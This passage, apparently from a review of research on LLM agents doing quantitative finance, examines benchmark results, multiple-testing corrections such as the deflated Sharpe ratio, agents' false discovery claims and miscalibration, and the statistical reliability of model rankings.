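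Li and colleagues followed 36 consecutive trials and sorted the hypotheses into six groups by the similarity of their wording. The system typically refined one idea for about five trials and then moved to another. It sometimes returned to an earlier idea, as in trial 26, which resembled trials 12 to 14. Eight trials, from five of the six groups, contributed factors to the final library.

The result suggests that no single direction produced all the useful factors. Li and colleagues also take it as a sign that exploring several directions pays off, but if the groups were about equal in size, eight trials picked at random would also cover about five of them. Similar wording is a weaker measure of whether ideas overlap than the return correlations in *Report2Alpha-Bench*, since two differently worded ideas can select the same stocks.

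The system's changes of direction came partly from its design. Li and colleagues prompt it to start with simple factors, make them gradually more complex, and restart in a new direction if several attempts fail. They also limit how long it can continue in one direction, to keep it from getting stuck.

They then compared three ways of deciding whether to work on factors or on the model next: choosing at random, letting the language model choose, and using a bandit algorithm. A bandit algorithm tracks how much each option has helped and favours the better one, but still tries the other occasionally. With the language model o3-mini, the resulting strategies returned 9.0% a year with random choices, 10.1% with the language model's choices and 14.2% with the bandit. With GPT-4o, the figures were 9.1%, 9.4% and 11.4%.

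The language model's own decisions were thus barely better than chance. The bandit's advantage is harder to interpret because it also completed more experiments in the same 12 hours (44 against 33 with o3-mini). The models are old and the choice had only two options, but the experiment is worth repeating because it isolates a single research decision and compares it with random choice.

### An agent that searches for accounting anomalies

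In *Can AI Do Financial Research?*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 search for anomalies, patterns in company accounts that predict stock returns. They are a different team from the one behind *FinForesight*. The agent combined 66 accounting variables with 24 operations, such as ratios and growth rates. It worked on eight pairs of themes, such as profitability and investment. For each pair, it proposed five formulas per round for seven rounds, or 280 formulas in total, and received each round's results on US stocks from 1963 to 2024 before proposing the next five.

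A formula counted as a success if it predicted returns in the expected direction with a t-statistic above 1.96. The success rate was 44% in the first round, fell to 36% in the second, rose to 78% in the sixth, and fell to 70% in the seventh. The strongest t-statistic rose from 4.47 to 6.26.

The agent's recorded reasoning includes some good examples of revision. It first assumed that companies with high profits per dollar of research spending would earn higher returns. The data showed a strong effect in the opposite direction, so the agent switched to the amount of research spending. In another search, it had been multiplying a company's growth by its new borrowing, but in the third round it replaced new borrowing with total debt, arguing that rapid growth is riskier for a company that already owes a lot. The new formula had a t-statistic of 4.35, and a refined version reached 5.39 one round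 later.

The rising success rate is weaker evidence of learning than it looks, because the agent's feedback came from the same data used to judge success. The agent could have raised the rate by understanding the market better or by repeating variants of what had already worked. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this, and report that in later rounds the agent often proposed close variants of earlier successes. They tried to limit this by requiring, in the prompt, at least one new mechanism per round.

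They then checked how many of the findings were distinct. Of the 280 formulas, 159 were successes, but only 38 still predicted returns when tested together with the others from the same pair of themes. Eight of the 38 earned returns that a standard five-factor model could not explain. In a separate test, 9 of 34 added something to the most similar published anomalies. Only about six to nine formulas passed the strictest tests.

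No published anomaly closely resembled the refined debt formula, and its return remained strong after controlling for the ten nearest ones, with a t-statistic of 4.75. But once the five-factor model accounted for known sources of return, what remained was statistically indistinguishable from zero, with a t-statistic of −0.37. The agent had found a new way to earn a return that investors could already get by other means. It could not have noticed this during the search, because its feedback did not include the five-factor test.

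Liu and colleagues also point out that seven of the ten survivors with the highest Sharpe ratios first appeared in the last four rounds. Those rounds contained 57% of all proposals, so we would expect about six of the ten to come from them even if the agent had learned nothing. A better test would let the agent revise its formulas using only data up to, say, 2004, then compare formulas from the first and last rounds on the years since. If the success rate still rose from round to round on those later years, the agent would have learned something about the market and not just about the sample.

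## Choosing among candidates and claiming a discovery

After its last backtest, an agent may have more than a hundred tested candidates. It must then choose one to commit to and judge whether that candidate is good enough to call a discovery. It can get either decision wrong even when every feature and backtest is correct.

### How good the best worthless candidate looks

Over y years of data, the measured annual Sharpe ratio of a strategy with no skill varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√y. For two years, that is 0.71, so a single candidate with no skill shows a ratio above 1.5 less than 2% of the time.

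An agent that keeps the best of N candidates keeps the largest of N such draws. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, approximate its expected value for unrelated candidates as

E[best] ≈ (1/√y) × [(1 − γ) Z⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ Z⁻¹(1 − 1/(N × e))]

Here Z⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. The constants γ and e are about 0.577 and 2.718. For 100 candidates, the two Z⁻¹ terms are 2.33 and 2.68. The bracket is then 0.423 × 2.33 + 0.577 × 2.68 = 2.53, and dividing by √2 for two years of data gives 1.79.

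| Worthless candidates | Best ratio, 1 year of data | 2 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 700 | 3.2 | 2.2 | 1.4 |

*Quant-Arena* stops at five candidates and *Report2Alpha-Bench* allows up to 700, so the same Sharpe ratio is much stronger evidence of a real effect in *Quant-Arena*. Bailey and colleagues also rearrange the formula to calculate how much data a search needs. With five years of data, a researcher can try about 45 unrelated, worthless strategies before the best one is expected to reach a ratio of 1 by chance. With two years, the limit is about seven.

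Fifty versions of the rebound strategy with slightly different windows count as far fewer than 50 candidates, because they make and lose money on the same days. But an agent can also benefit from more luck than the formula allows for if it builds new candidates from earlier winners. The four best of 100 worthless candidates on two years of data have an average ratio of about 1.5. If their returns are uncorrelated and equally volatile, an equal mix of the four has a ratio of about 3.0. The mix is counted as just one more candidate, and for 101 candidates the formula still allows for a ratio of only 1.8.

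This may be one reason some factors in *Report2Alpha-Bench* passed the required research-period ratio of 3 and then failed. The runs produced an average of 139 candidates each. The best of 139 unrelated, worthless candidates would have a ratio of only about 2.0 over the research period, so luck from picking the best of many can't easily explain a factor like Muse Spark's, which fell from 3.27 to 0.29. Repeated revision toward whatever had worked or a change in the market could explain the drop.

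### Two corrections and what they need

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, build the number of attempts into a test of the winning strategy:

DSR = Z[(SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − g₃ SR + ((g₄ − 1)/4) SR²)]

SR is the winner's daily Sharpe ratio, and T is the number of days. SR₀ is the best ratio expected from luck, calculated from the formula above with the actual spread of the candidates' ratios in place of 1/√y. The skewness of the returns, g₃, is negative if the strategy usually earns a little and occasionally loses a lot, and their kurtosis, g₄, is high if extreme days are common. Negative skewness and high kurtosis both make a short record less trustworthy.

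Suppose the best of 100 unrelated candidates has an annual Sharpe ratio of 2.5 over 500 days, its returns are normally distributed, and the candidates' ratios vary as much as they would by luck alone. The deflated Sharpe ratio is then 0.84, below the usual standard of 0.95. If the agent had tested only this one strategy, the same calculation with SR₀ = 0 would give 0.9998.

Most of these inputs are easy to get, but the number of unrelated candidates is not. An evaluator has to estimate it from the correlations between the candidates, which requires a record of everything the agent tried.

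The probability of backtest overfitting evaluates the selection process rather than the selected candidate. *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) defines it as the probability that the candidate with the best past results ranks below the median on new data. Estimating it requires the daily returns of every candidate. The evaluator divides the period into 16 blocks and goes through all 12,870 ways of choosing eight of them. Each time, the evaluator finds the best candidate on the chosen eight blocks and checks its rank on the other eight. The estimate is the share of splits in which that candidate ranks in the lower half. A value near 50% means that choosing the candidate with the best past results was no more likely to yield an above-median candidate than choosing at random.

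In one simulation by Bailey and colleagues, 99 of 100 strategies had a Sharpe ratio of 0 and the last had a ratio of 1. Over 1,000 days, the probability of overfitting was 0.7 to 0.8. When the good strategy's ratio was 2, the probability fell to between 0.1 and 0.2. It could exceed 0.5 because the researchers had adjusted each series to have exactly its intended ratio over the whole period, so a worthless strategy that was lucky in one half had to be unlucky in the other. Even allowing for this, the simulation shows how easy it is to miss one decent strategy among 100 with about four years of data.

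The method is hard to apply to AI agents. Bailey and colleagues recommend entering only the final result of a search that uses earlier results to decide what to try next. An agent's whole run is such a search, so strictly it supplies one candidate, and an evaluator would need dozens of runs to estimate anything. Bailey and colleagues also warn against using the measure as a target, since an agent could overfit to it too.

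They criticize the usual alternative, a single held-out period, partly because it ignores how many strategies the researcher tried. This objection is weaker when an evaluator holds the data and tests one frozen strategy once, because the 699 rejected candidates can't then make the winner look better on the sealed data. Their other objections still apply, especially that a good strategy may fail over a short period and a bad one may succeed.

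### What agents pick

In *Report2Alpha-Bench*, the fixed rule scored 48.4 on average and the agents' own picks scored 35.9. The 95% interval for the difference is 5.7 to 15.9 points. Zhang and colleagues caution against reading this gap as a measure of ability, because the agents' instructions did not match the official score. The prompt penalised turnover, which the score ignores, and weighted a factor's logic at 80% and its performance at 20%. It also favoured stable results and few parameters. The agents never received the exact Sharpe ratio that the rule uses to sort candidates.

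The rule also gained more from combining factors, because it selected 3.8 per run and the agents only about 1.6. A fairer comparison is with the single candidate that did best in the research period. That candidate scored 41.0 on average, still about five points more than the agents.

Three runs account for all of that gap. Sol's picks on two reports and DeepSeek's on one scored 0, while the best research-period candidates in those runs scored between 57 and 67. In the other 25 runs, the agents' picks scored 1.6 points higher on average. Because of the pass mark, a slightly worse choice can lower a run's score by more than 33 points.

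The agents' judgement nevertheless added little. Picking at random from the 20 candidates with the best research-period results would have given an expected score of 35.3, compared with the agents' 35.9. Repeating only the final choice, with a prompt that states the official score, would take little work and would show whether the agents chose badly or followed unsuitable instructions.

Agents in *Quant-Arena* also often passed over the candidate with the best research-period return. Qian and colleagues looked at the highest-scoring run of each of the nine models, and only three of these agents committed that candidate. This may not have been a mistake, because a small lead can be due to chance. If two candidates each have a daily volatility of 1% and their returns have a correlation of 0.9, the difference between their annual returns has a standard error of about 5 percentage points after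 two years. An agent therefore has good reason to ignore a lead of 3 points. The evaluator ran only the committed programs on 2024 data. Running the rejected ones too would show whether these agents chose well.

Relying on one recent result can lead agents to choose a poor model. On the Everesteer platform, Bencsik and colleagues found that 96% of valid standalone runs scored below zero on the practice year, although 98% scored above zero in all four later rounds. Across 361 models on the platform, the rank correlation between the practice score and the average later score was −0.62, so choosing the model with the best practice score would have been considerably worse than choosing at random.

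An agent could have guarded against this by considering how much weight to give one year. The training file covered about 25 years, so if all years are equally informative, the practice year is one observation out of 26. An agent could reasonably give a recent year more weight than that, in case the market had changed permanently. But the agents that inverted their predictions gave the practice year more weight than all the other years combined. At least one agent did so after copying an inverted entry that another agent had put at the top of the practice leaderboard.

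These percentages come from many models in a single market history. They show that a practice year can mislead almost every agent at once, but not how often this happens.

### Claims of discovery when nothing is there

Researchers can't tell from real market data whether a rejected pattern was genuine, so Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, simulated returns for which the answer was known. (Liu, the sole author, was not on either of the Liu teams cited above.) In each sample, an agent received 700 months of returns and eight anonymous predictors. It could run code and test models, with a combined limit of 40 calls. It then had to say whether its model would forecast the next 360 months better than the simple average of all past returns, and it could answer that no model would.

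The returns followed

r_(t+1) = μ + β x_t + ε_(t+1)

where x is one of the eight predictors and ε is noise. In 110 of the 350 samples, β was zero and no predictor had any value. In the rest, the true predictor explained 0.25%, 0.5% or 1% of the variation in returns. Some predictors changed very slowly from month to month, which makes false patterns more likely.

Liu compared the agents with a conventional procedure that tests the eight predictors and the average return of the past 12 months. The procedure uses Holm's correction for multiple tests, which requires the strongest of the nine results to have a p-value below 0.05/9, or about 0.0056.

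| | Claims without a signal | Claims with a 1% signal | Detection compared with an equally permissive test, new simulations | Same comparison, agents' own samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34% | 74% | −10 points | +6 points |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 16% | 57% | −10 points | −1 point |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 44% | 84% | −3 points | +11 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 35% | 44% | −42 points | −26 points |
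| Conventional test | 8% | 56% | | |

Terra found far more of the real signals than the conventional test did, but anyone can find more by making more claims. Liu therefore loosened the test until its false-positive rate matched each agent's, and compared detection again. He did this once with thousands of new simulated samples and once with the samples the agents had analysed. None of the three commercial models was clearly better or worse than the equally permissive test, since all their intervals include zero. The open model Qwen3-32B was clearly worse, and it claimed a discovery almost as often when there was no signal as when there was one.

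Opus, Terra and Qwen3-32B made false claims in 34% to 44% of the samples, close to the rate expected without a correction for multiple tests. With nine independent tests at the 5% level, at least one passes by chance 37% of the time. This suggests that the models did not adjust enough for the number of tests they ran, though it doesn't prove that they skipped the correction.

The design favours the conventional test in one respect, because the only real pattern was a straight-line relationship with one of the supplied predictors, which the test checks directly. An agent that can find complicated relationships could not benefit from that skill.

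### One sentence about the standard of evidence

Liu had not told the agents how much evidence to require. In a second experiment, he added one sentence to the prompt, instructing the three commercial models to claim success only if they would reject the hypothesis of no predictability at the 5% level after accounting for every specification they had tried. He did not name a test.

| | False claims, original prompt | False claims, with the rule | Signals found, original prompt | Signals found, with the rule |
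|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34% | 3% | 74% | 45% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% | 0% | 59% | 6% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 41% | 1% | 71% | 15% |

The sentence nearly eliminated false claims. Suppose 100 of 1,000 data sets contain a 1% signal. With the original prompt, Opus would make 74 correct claims and about 306 false ones, so about one claim in five would be right. With the sentence added, it would make 45 correct claims and about 27 false ones. It would miss 29 more real signals, but about three in five of its claims would be right, enough for a user to take them seriously.

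The rule reduced detection of signals much more for Sol and Terra. A conventional test strict enough to make false claims in 1% of samples finds about 25% of the signals, while Terra found 15% and Sol 6%. Both became more cautious than their instructions required. Some loss was unavoidable because the signals were weak. With 700 months of data, a predictor that explains 1% of the variation in returns has an expected t-statistic of about √(700 × 0.01) = 2.6, just below the threshold of 2.8 for the strongest of nine results.

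Wording that contained no data also changed the agents' conclusions. Liu gave the three models 160 samples with an extra optimistic sentence, an extra sceptical one or neither. The optimistic sentence mentioned prior research indicating a real signal, and the sceptical one called success very unlikely. Opus claimed a discovery in 32% of samples with the sceptical sentence, 46% with neither and 61% with the optimistic one. In the same order, the rates were 19%, 38% and 59% for Sol, and 34%, 68% and 87% for Terra.

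Some change is reasonable, since a careful analyst would demand less evidence for an effect that earlier research supports. But the optimistic sentence also raised the number of claims in samples with no signal. If a manager tells an agent that an idea is promising, the agent's later agreement is weak evidence for the idea.

Liu generated these samples from a limited set of past market movements, so they contained repetitions that some of the models' programs exploited. Terra's programs did so most often with the neutral and optimistic prompts. When Liu counted every such case against the effect, the gap between Terra's optimistic and sceptical rates shrank from 53 to 42 points, so the flaw can account for only part of the gap.

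The agents also stated how likely their models were to beat the average. In the main experiment, when agents using commercial models claimed success, they gave average probabilities of 59% to 69% but were right only 35% to 48% of the time. The probabilities added almost no information beyond the yes-or-no verdict, so a user could not have used them to tell which claims were reliable.

### A system in which the model only proposes

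Liu suggests letting the agent search but judging its results by a rule that the researcher fixes in advance. When he applied a standard forecast test to the agents' models on the later 360 months, the test produced false positives in no more than 5% of samples but detected only 25% to 28% of the 1% signals.

Zhang (2026), in *Hard to Fool*, builds a complete research system on this principle. (Henry Zhang is an independent researcher, not a member of the *Report2Alpha-Bench* team.) The language model can't write code. It fills in a short form with a hypothesis and a reason, and the hypothesis may use only a fixed vocabulary of entry times, price signals and option trades. Ordinary software then does everything else:

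- Before the first test, it freezes the data periods, trading costs, number of trials and pass marks.
- It refuses duplicates and near-duplicates, so a budget of 50 trials buys 50 different ideas.
- It tests candidates on a discovery period and passes at most three to a later validation period.
- It opens the final holdout once, after recording that it is about to do so. If the program crashes at that point, the holdout still counts as used.
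- It records every proposal, refusal, crash and result in a ledger. Each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the one before it, so anyone can detect a later change.

A candidate must pass every gate at every stage, however high its total score. Among other things, it must make money after costs, even when those costs are raised, make enough trades, and have a positive lower bound on its average profit. The bound comes from repeatedly resampling the weeks of the record, and it is positive only if about 95% of the resamples are profitable.

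The ledger also records the attempts that statistical corrections must account for. But corrections can't repair a faulty backtest. Zhang cites an experiment by Gençay in which a planted strategy used future prices, had a Sharpe ratio of 35, and passed both the deflated Sharpe ratio test and the test for overfitting.

Zhang's best example concerns options on QQQ, a fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100 index. The language model proposed selling options that insured the buyer against a fall in the fund and expired the same day. It would sell them on Mondays and Tuesdays if their price was high enough, and a second option would cap the loss.

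| | Discovery | Validation | Holdout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpe ratio after costs | 2.94 | 3.34 | 0.26 |
| Profit per trade, as a share of the maximum payout | 5.69% | 4.82% | 0.52% |
| Trades | 221 | 43 | 72 |

A system that accepted any strategy with a validation ratio above 3 would have traded this one. In the holdout, the strategy made a small profit and passed eight of nine gates, but the software rejected it because it lost money in one half of the period.

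The fall doesn't show that the strategy was worthless, because the holdout covered only six months. An annual Sharpe ratio measured over half a year has a standard error of about 1.4, so a strategy with a true ratio of 1.5 would show 0.26 or less almost one time in five. The result is still a good reason not to trade the strategy on the assumption that it is as good as advertised.

### Real effects that strict gates reject

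Zhang believes the system rejected at least one real effect. Selling the same kind of insurance on SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, passed the discovery and validation gates at a low assumed trading cost. Zhang then removed the profit that came from the general rise of the market. The remaining profit was positive in both periods, but its lower bound was slightly below zero. The strategy's worst weeks came at the start of sudden market shocks, which nobody could have predicted from the day before. Zhang still rejected the strategy because the pass mark had been fixed before the test.

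A rough calculation shows how often this should happen. In Zhang's standard design for SPY, discovery covers six years, validation three, and the holdout everything from 2025 on, or about 1.8 years. Suppose that the positive lower bound is the only gate, the returns are normally distributed and just one candidate reaches validation. The chances of passing are then:

| True Sharpe ratio | Discovery | Validation | Holdout | All three |
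|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 79% | 53% | 38% | 16% |
| 2 | over 99% | 97% | 85% | 82% |

The system would accept a worthless strategy about once in 8,000 attempts, but it would also reject five out of six strategies with a true ratio of 1, which many funds would be glad to have. The additional gates make it less likely to accept either kind. Validation also requires a profit in each of three calendar years, which a strategy with a true ratio of 1 achieves only about 59% of the time.

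Two findings passed across roughly two dozen sets of tests. One is that stocks with an unusually large share of their trading outside the public exchanges tend to do worse over the following days and weeks. The other, which resembles the rebound hypothesis, is that the stocks that fall most on days when the whole market crashes tend to recover. The evidence for the second is weaker than a pass suggests, because Zhang had set out to test the opposite idea, that large moves in single stocks continue. The paper presents both as research findings, not trading strategies.

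The gates also let some errors through at first. One options strategy passed validation with a Sharpe ratio of 2.27, although 56% of its profit came from the market's rise. In a search of 232 simple rules, four passed discovery, some buying after a 20-day fall and the others after a 20-day rise. Since opposite conditions both worked, the condition was useless, and the profit came from owning funds in a rising market. Zhang later added checks for both problems, but a new kind of mistake could still pass.

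The proposer in the standard setup is a small language model with 7 billion parameters and a narrow vocabulary, so the many rejected proposals are poor evidence about what a leading model could find. The software would evaluate a stronger model's proposals in the same way, so testing one would be easy.

How strict the gates should be depends on the cost of each error. Trading a worthless strategy loses a fund money until it notices, while rejecting a sound one only forgoes profit. The fund can also revisit a rejection, because Zhang's system can register a strategy and the code that will evaluate it before the relevant data exist. The SPY strategy narrowly failed, so a fund could register it unchanged and test it on the next few years of prices.

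## How far a score measures the skill of a model

In *Report2Alpha-Bench*, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 74.7 and GPT-6.1 Terra scored 56.6. Sol may be better at quantitative research, but the gap might shrink or disappear in other market years, on other brokerage reports, or if both models were run again. These are separate sources of luck, so testing for one does not rule out the others.

### How long a record has to be

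A strategy's t-statistic is roughly its annual Sharpe ratio times the square root of the number of years, so a ratio of 2 is hard to reach by luck over the 485 test days that Zhang and colleagues use. Halving the ratio quadruples the time needed, so a ratio of 1 takes four years to reach a t-statistic of 2, and a ratio of 0.5 takes 16. Even after 16 years, a strategy with a true ratio of 0.5 has only an even chance of showing a t-statistic above 2, because the measured value varies around the true one. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 32 years.

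This rule assumes that each day's return is independent of the next. If neighbouring daily returns have a correlation of 0.1, 485 days contain about as much information as 397 independent ones, and the t-statistic for a Sharpe ratio of 2 falls from 2.8 to 2.5. *Testing Sharpe ratio* (2019) gives tables of the minimum ratio required for different record lengths and correlations.

A benchmark mostly compares strategies with each other. The difference between two Sharpe ratios has a standard error of about √(2(1 − ρ)/y), where ρ is the correlation between the two strategies' returns and y is the number of years. With ρ = 0.5 and 485 days, the standard error is 0.72, or 12 points on the scale of *Report2Alpha-Bench*. On a single report, a gap of 20 points between two models could easily come from the choice of test period rather than a difference in skill.

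### Why 3,042 stocks are not 3,042 tests

*Quant-Arena* ranks 3,042 stocks every day, which looks like an enormous sample. But stocks move together. If a strategy favours banks and banks have a good day, many of its predictions come right at once, for one reason. When n predictions have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent predictions. With a correlation of only 0.01, 3,042 stocks are worth about 97.

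Treating stocks as independent makes weak results look much stronger than they are. A RankIC of 0.02 over one year would then have a t-statistic of about 17. The sound method is to compute one rank correlation per day and measure how much it varies from day to day. If its standard deviation is 0.1, the same RankIC has a t-statistic of about 3. Even this method overstates significance for the overlapping 20-day targets of Bencsik and colleagues, since four years contain only about 50 non-overlapping 20-day periods.

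Zhang and colleagues account for persistence by resampling blocks of days. They draw 20-day blocks at random, with repeats, from the 485 test days until they have a new record of the same length, then recompute every score. They repeat this 2,000 times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. They use blocks because drawing single days would break up a factor's good months and make the interval too narrow.

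| Model | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 74.7 | 56.6–86.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 56.6 | 45.3–72.9 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 35.8 | 21.5–52.9 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 26.2 | 15.3–41.4 |

The intervals for Sol and Terra overlap, but the difference between the two models is still significant (p = 0.012). Each resample uses the same days for every model, so a month that was good for all of them cancels out of the difference.

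### Other days or other reports

That p-value concerns only whether, among the 28 finished programs, Sol's would still beat Terra's on similar days. To test whether Sol would also win on seven different reports, Zhang and colleagues use a sign-flip test. If the two models are equally good, either one could have been ahead by the observed margin on each report. They therefore flip the signs of the seven differences in all 128 possible combinations and count how often the average gap is at least as large as the real one.

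| Pair | Gap in points | p-value, other days | p-value, other reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sol and Terra | 18.1 | 0.012 | 0.359 |
| Sol and DeepSeek | 38.9 | below 0.001 | 0.062 |
| Sol and Muse Spark | 48.5 | below 0.001 | 0.047 |
| Terra and DeepSeek | 20.8 | below 0.001 | 0.062 |
| Terra and Muse Spark | 30.4 | 0.001 | 0.062 |
| DeepSeek and Muse Spark | 9.6 | 0.113 | 0.500 |

With seven reports, even a model that won every time would get a p-value of 0.016, so this test can miss real differences. Sol's lead over Terra comes entirely from two reports, where Terra scored 0 and Sol scored about 70 and 67. On the other five, Terra was ahead by an average of 2 points. Sol was more dependable in this sample, but there is little sign that its successful runs were better than Terra's.

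The order of the four models is more reliable than any single gap between their scores. When Zhang and colleagues removed the two reports on which the models differed most, the order stayed the same, with average scores of 69.4, 49.3, 39.4 and 36.7.

### The same model, run again

An agent that receives the same prompt twice usually writes two different programs. Bencsik and colleagues measure how much this matters by calculating the share of variation that the choice of language model explains:

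η² = Σ n_m (x̄_m − x̄)² / Σ (x_mi − x̄)²

Here x_mi is the score of run i by model m, x̄_m is that model's average over its n_m runs, and x̄ is the average of all runs. The numerator measures the variation between models, and the denominator measures the total variation between runs.

Suppose model A scores 0.10, 0.12 and 0.14 in three runs, and model B scores 0.12, 0.14 and 0.16. B scores 0.02 higher on average, but the choice of model explains only 27% of the variation in scores. If an evaluator compared one run of each model, A would score higher in one of the nine possible pairings and tie in two.

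In the standalone experiments, the share was below half on seven of the ten prompts. It was 18% for the signed equal-weight model, 23% for ridge regression and 71% for LightGBM on ranks. Even the low shares overstate the differences between models, because four equally good models with five runs each would produce an average share of 3/19, or about 16%, by chance alone. The 18% for the signed equal-weight model, the simplest prompt, is close to that average.

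The share also depends on which models are tested, since adding a very weak one would raise it. When the share is low, one run of each model is weak evidence of which is better, but the models may still differ in skill. Bencsik and colleagues calculate that detecting a gap of one standard deviation with 80% probability takes 17 runs per model, or 27 for a fair comparison of all pairs among four models. At their listed costs of $0.07 to $1.00 per standalone run, 27 runs of each of the four models would cost about $39. The same number of runs would be much more expensive in *Report2Alpha-Bench*, where each run takes hours and tens of millions of tokens.

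*Quant-Arena* and *Report2Alpha-Bench* ran each configuration once. Qian and colleagues did run each model at several levels of reasoning effort, and GPT-5.6 Terra's scores spanned 14.5 points across its six levels. The scores of the nine models, each at its highest effort, spanned 18.8 points. Terra's range reflects both effort and luck, but it is large enough to make the middle of the leaderboard uninformative.

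Wang compared 54 pairs of runs by agents that trade US stocks. The runs in each pair differed only in the random seed, yet their returns differed by 5.2 percentage points on average. If returns are roughly normally distributed, the standard deviation of a single run is about 4.6 points, and the best and worst of six equally good models with one run each would typically be about 12 points apart. The gap between Wang's best and worst models in 2026 was 8.7 points. Three of the six models had several runs, which should narrow the expected gap somewhat, but the ranking could still be mostly luck.

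Those agents make a new decision every week, which adds randomness throughout the test. *AlphaForgeBench* reports that models trading directly make different trades when given the same data, even at the setting meant to make their answers repeatable. The benchmark therefore scores strategy code and averages over several runs. Scores still vary with the program a model happens to write.

More runs also can't remove the luck that comes from testing on a single market period. On Everesteer's platform, the daily results of Opus agents with the least restrictive prompt correlated at 0.81. By the formula given above for stocks, eight such agents provide about as much evidence as 1.2 independent ones. If their shared approach happened to suit those four years, all eight would look skilled, and so would a hundred more runs.

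### Opposite rankings

On Everesteer's platform, Claude Opus 5.5 returned 20.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol returned 2.2%. In *Quant-Arena*, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra both finished ahead of Opus 5.5. Luck is unlikely to explain either result. The gap on the platform remains statistically significant after a correction for all the tests in the study, and in *Quant-Arena* both GPT-6 models beat Opus 5.5 at all five effort levels.

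The two tests differ in almost everything else:

| | Everesteer platform | *Quant-Arena* |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra |
| Harness | Claude Code or Codex | The benchmark's standard harness |
| Data | 178 ready-made features | Raw records of orders and trades |
| Market | Futures, four undisclosed years | Chinese stocks, 2024 |
| Score | Accuracy, originality and staking | Mainly return above the market |

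The model version alone could explain the reversal, since GPT-6 Sol is newer than GPT-5.6 Sol. The harness could also matter. In *MLExpert* (2026), a paper on training models for machine-learning engineering, the small model Nex-N2.5-mini won medals in 47.0% of attempts at 22 Kaggle competitions with the paper's own harness and in 36.4% with Claude Code.

The ranking even reverses inside *Quant-Arena*. These are average total scores over the five effort levels that the three models share:

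| | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 38.5 | 39.5 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 24.7 | 45.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 31.6 | 48.0 |

Without feedback, Opus beat both GPT-6 models at every effort level. Opus wrote better first drafts, but the GPT-6 models gained much more from testing theirs. "Better at quantitative research" can therefore mean different things even when the market, data and scoring rule are the same. The models' different gains from feedback may have contributed to the conflict between the studies, because the feedback on Everesteer's platform came from a misleading practice year, and a model that uses feedback well would have gained less from it.

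So the two studies don't show that either company's models are better at this work in general, or that GPT-6 Sol is better at it than GPT-5.6 Sol. Running GPT-5.6 Sol in *Quant-Arena* and GPT-6 Sol on Everesteer's platform would show how much of the conflict between their results comes from the model version.

### What the agents have to beat

A return is hard to interpret without something to compare it with, and Wang's benchmark has unusually good comparisons. Its agents traded 56 large US companies in the crash and rebound of 2020, the falling market of 2022, and the rising market of January to November 2026. They made trading decisions once a week, could hold up to ten stocks, and could not sell short. Six models, from the small Llama 3.2 3B to Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed 91 runs.

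The table compares the models' average returns, from runs with disguised names and dates, with passive holdings and simple rules:

| | 2020 | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPY, the S&P 500 fund | 17.2% | −18.6% | 12.1% |
| All 56 stocks, equal amounts | 40.1% | −12.4% | 11.4% |
| Trend-following rule | 67.4% | −5.9% | 19.0% |
| Four other simple rules | 2.2% to 27.6% | −16.3% to −4.2% | −6.5% to 4.9% |
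| Six language models | 0.9% to 25.4% | −8.4% to 1.4% | −0.6% to 8.1% |

A trend-following rule made more money than every agent in 2020 and 2026. In 2022, five of the six models lost less than the rule or made a small profit, so Wang's conclusion that the rule beat every agent doesn't hold for that year. The rule was also the best of five in two of the three years, and nobody could have known beforehand to choose it. The models look respectable when compared with the other four rules.

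The equal-weight portfolio shows that the choice of companies skews every row except SPY. The 56 companies are large today, which means many of them did very well after 2020, so any portfolio drawn from the list had an advantage. An agent that beat SPY in 2020 may have done so because of the list.

The agents also held a lot of cash. In 2026, they had an average of 57% of their money in stocks. A constant 57% in SPY would have earned about 7% before interest on the rest, close to what four of the six models earned. To separate such effects from stock picking, Wang fits each run's daily returns to

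r_t = α + β₁M_t + β₂Z_t + β₃G_t + β₄W_t + e_t

Here r is the return above that of short-term government debt, M is the market's return above the same reference, and Z, G and W are the returns to small companies, growth companies and recent winners. Each β measures an exposure. Alpha is the average return left over, where skill at choosing stocks would show. If the market gains 10% and an agent with a market exposure of 0.5 gains 6%, 5 points come from exposure and alpha is 1 point.

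None of the 91 runs had a significant alpha, and the largest t-statistic in either direction was 1.79. In the median run, exposures made up 78% of the return, counting gains and losses from each part by absolute size. These results are weak evidence against individual agents because a typical run's alpha has a standard error of 7.2% a year. The test would almost always miss a true alpha of 5%, which would be excellent. The average alpha over all runs is more informative. It was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%, so as a group these agents did not pick stocks well.

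Comparing real trades with random ones tests skill without a model of returns. Wang replaced the stock in every purchase and sale with a random one from the same sector on the same day, and repeated this 1,000 times. Without skill, the real decisions would rank on average at the 50th percentile of these alternatives, and they ranked at the 54th. Seven runs ranked above the 95th percentile and six below the 5th, while chance would put about five in each group. Because the random stocks come from the same list as the real ones, the comparison also removes the advantage of choosing from today's large companies.

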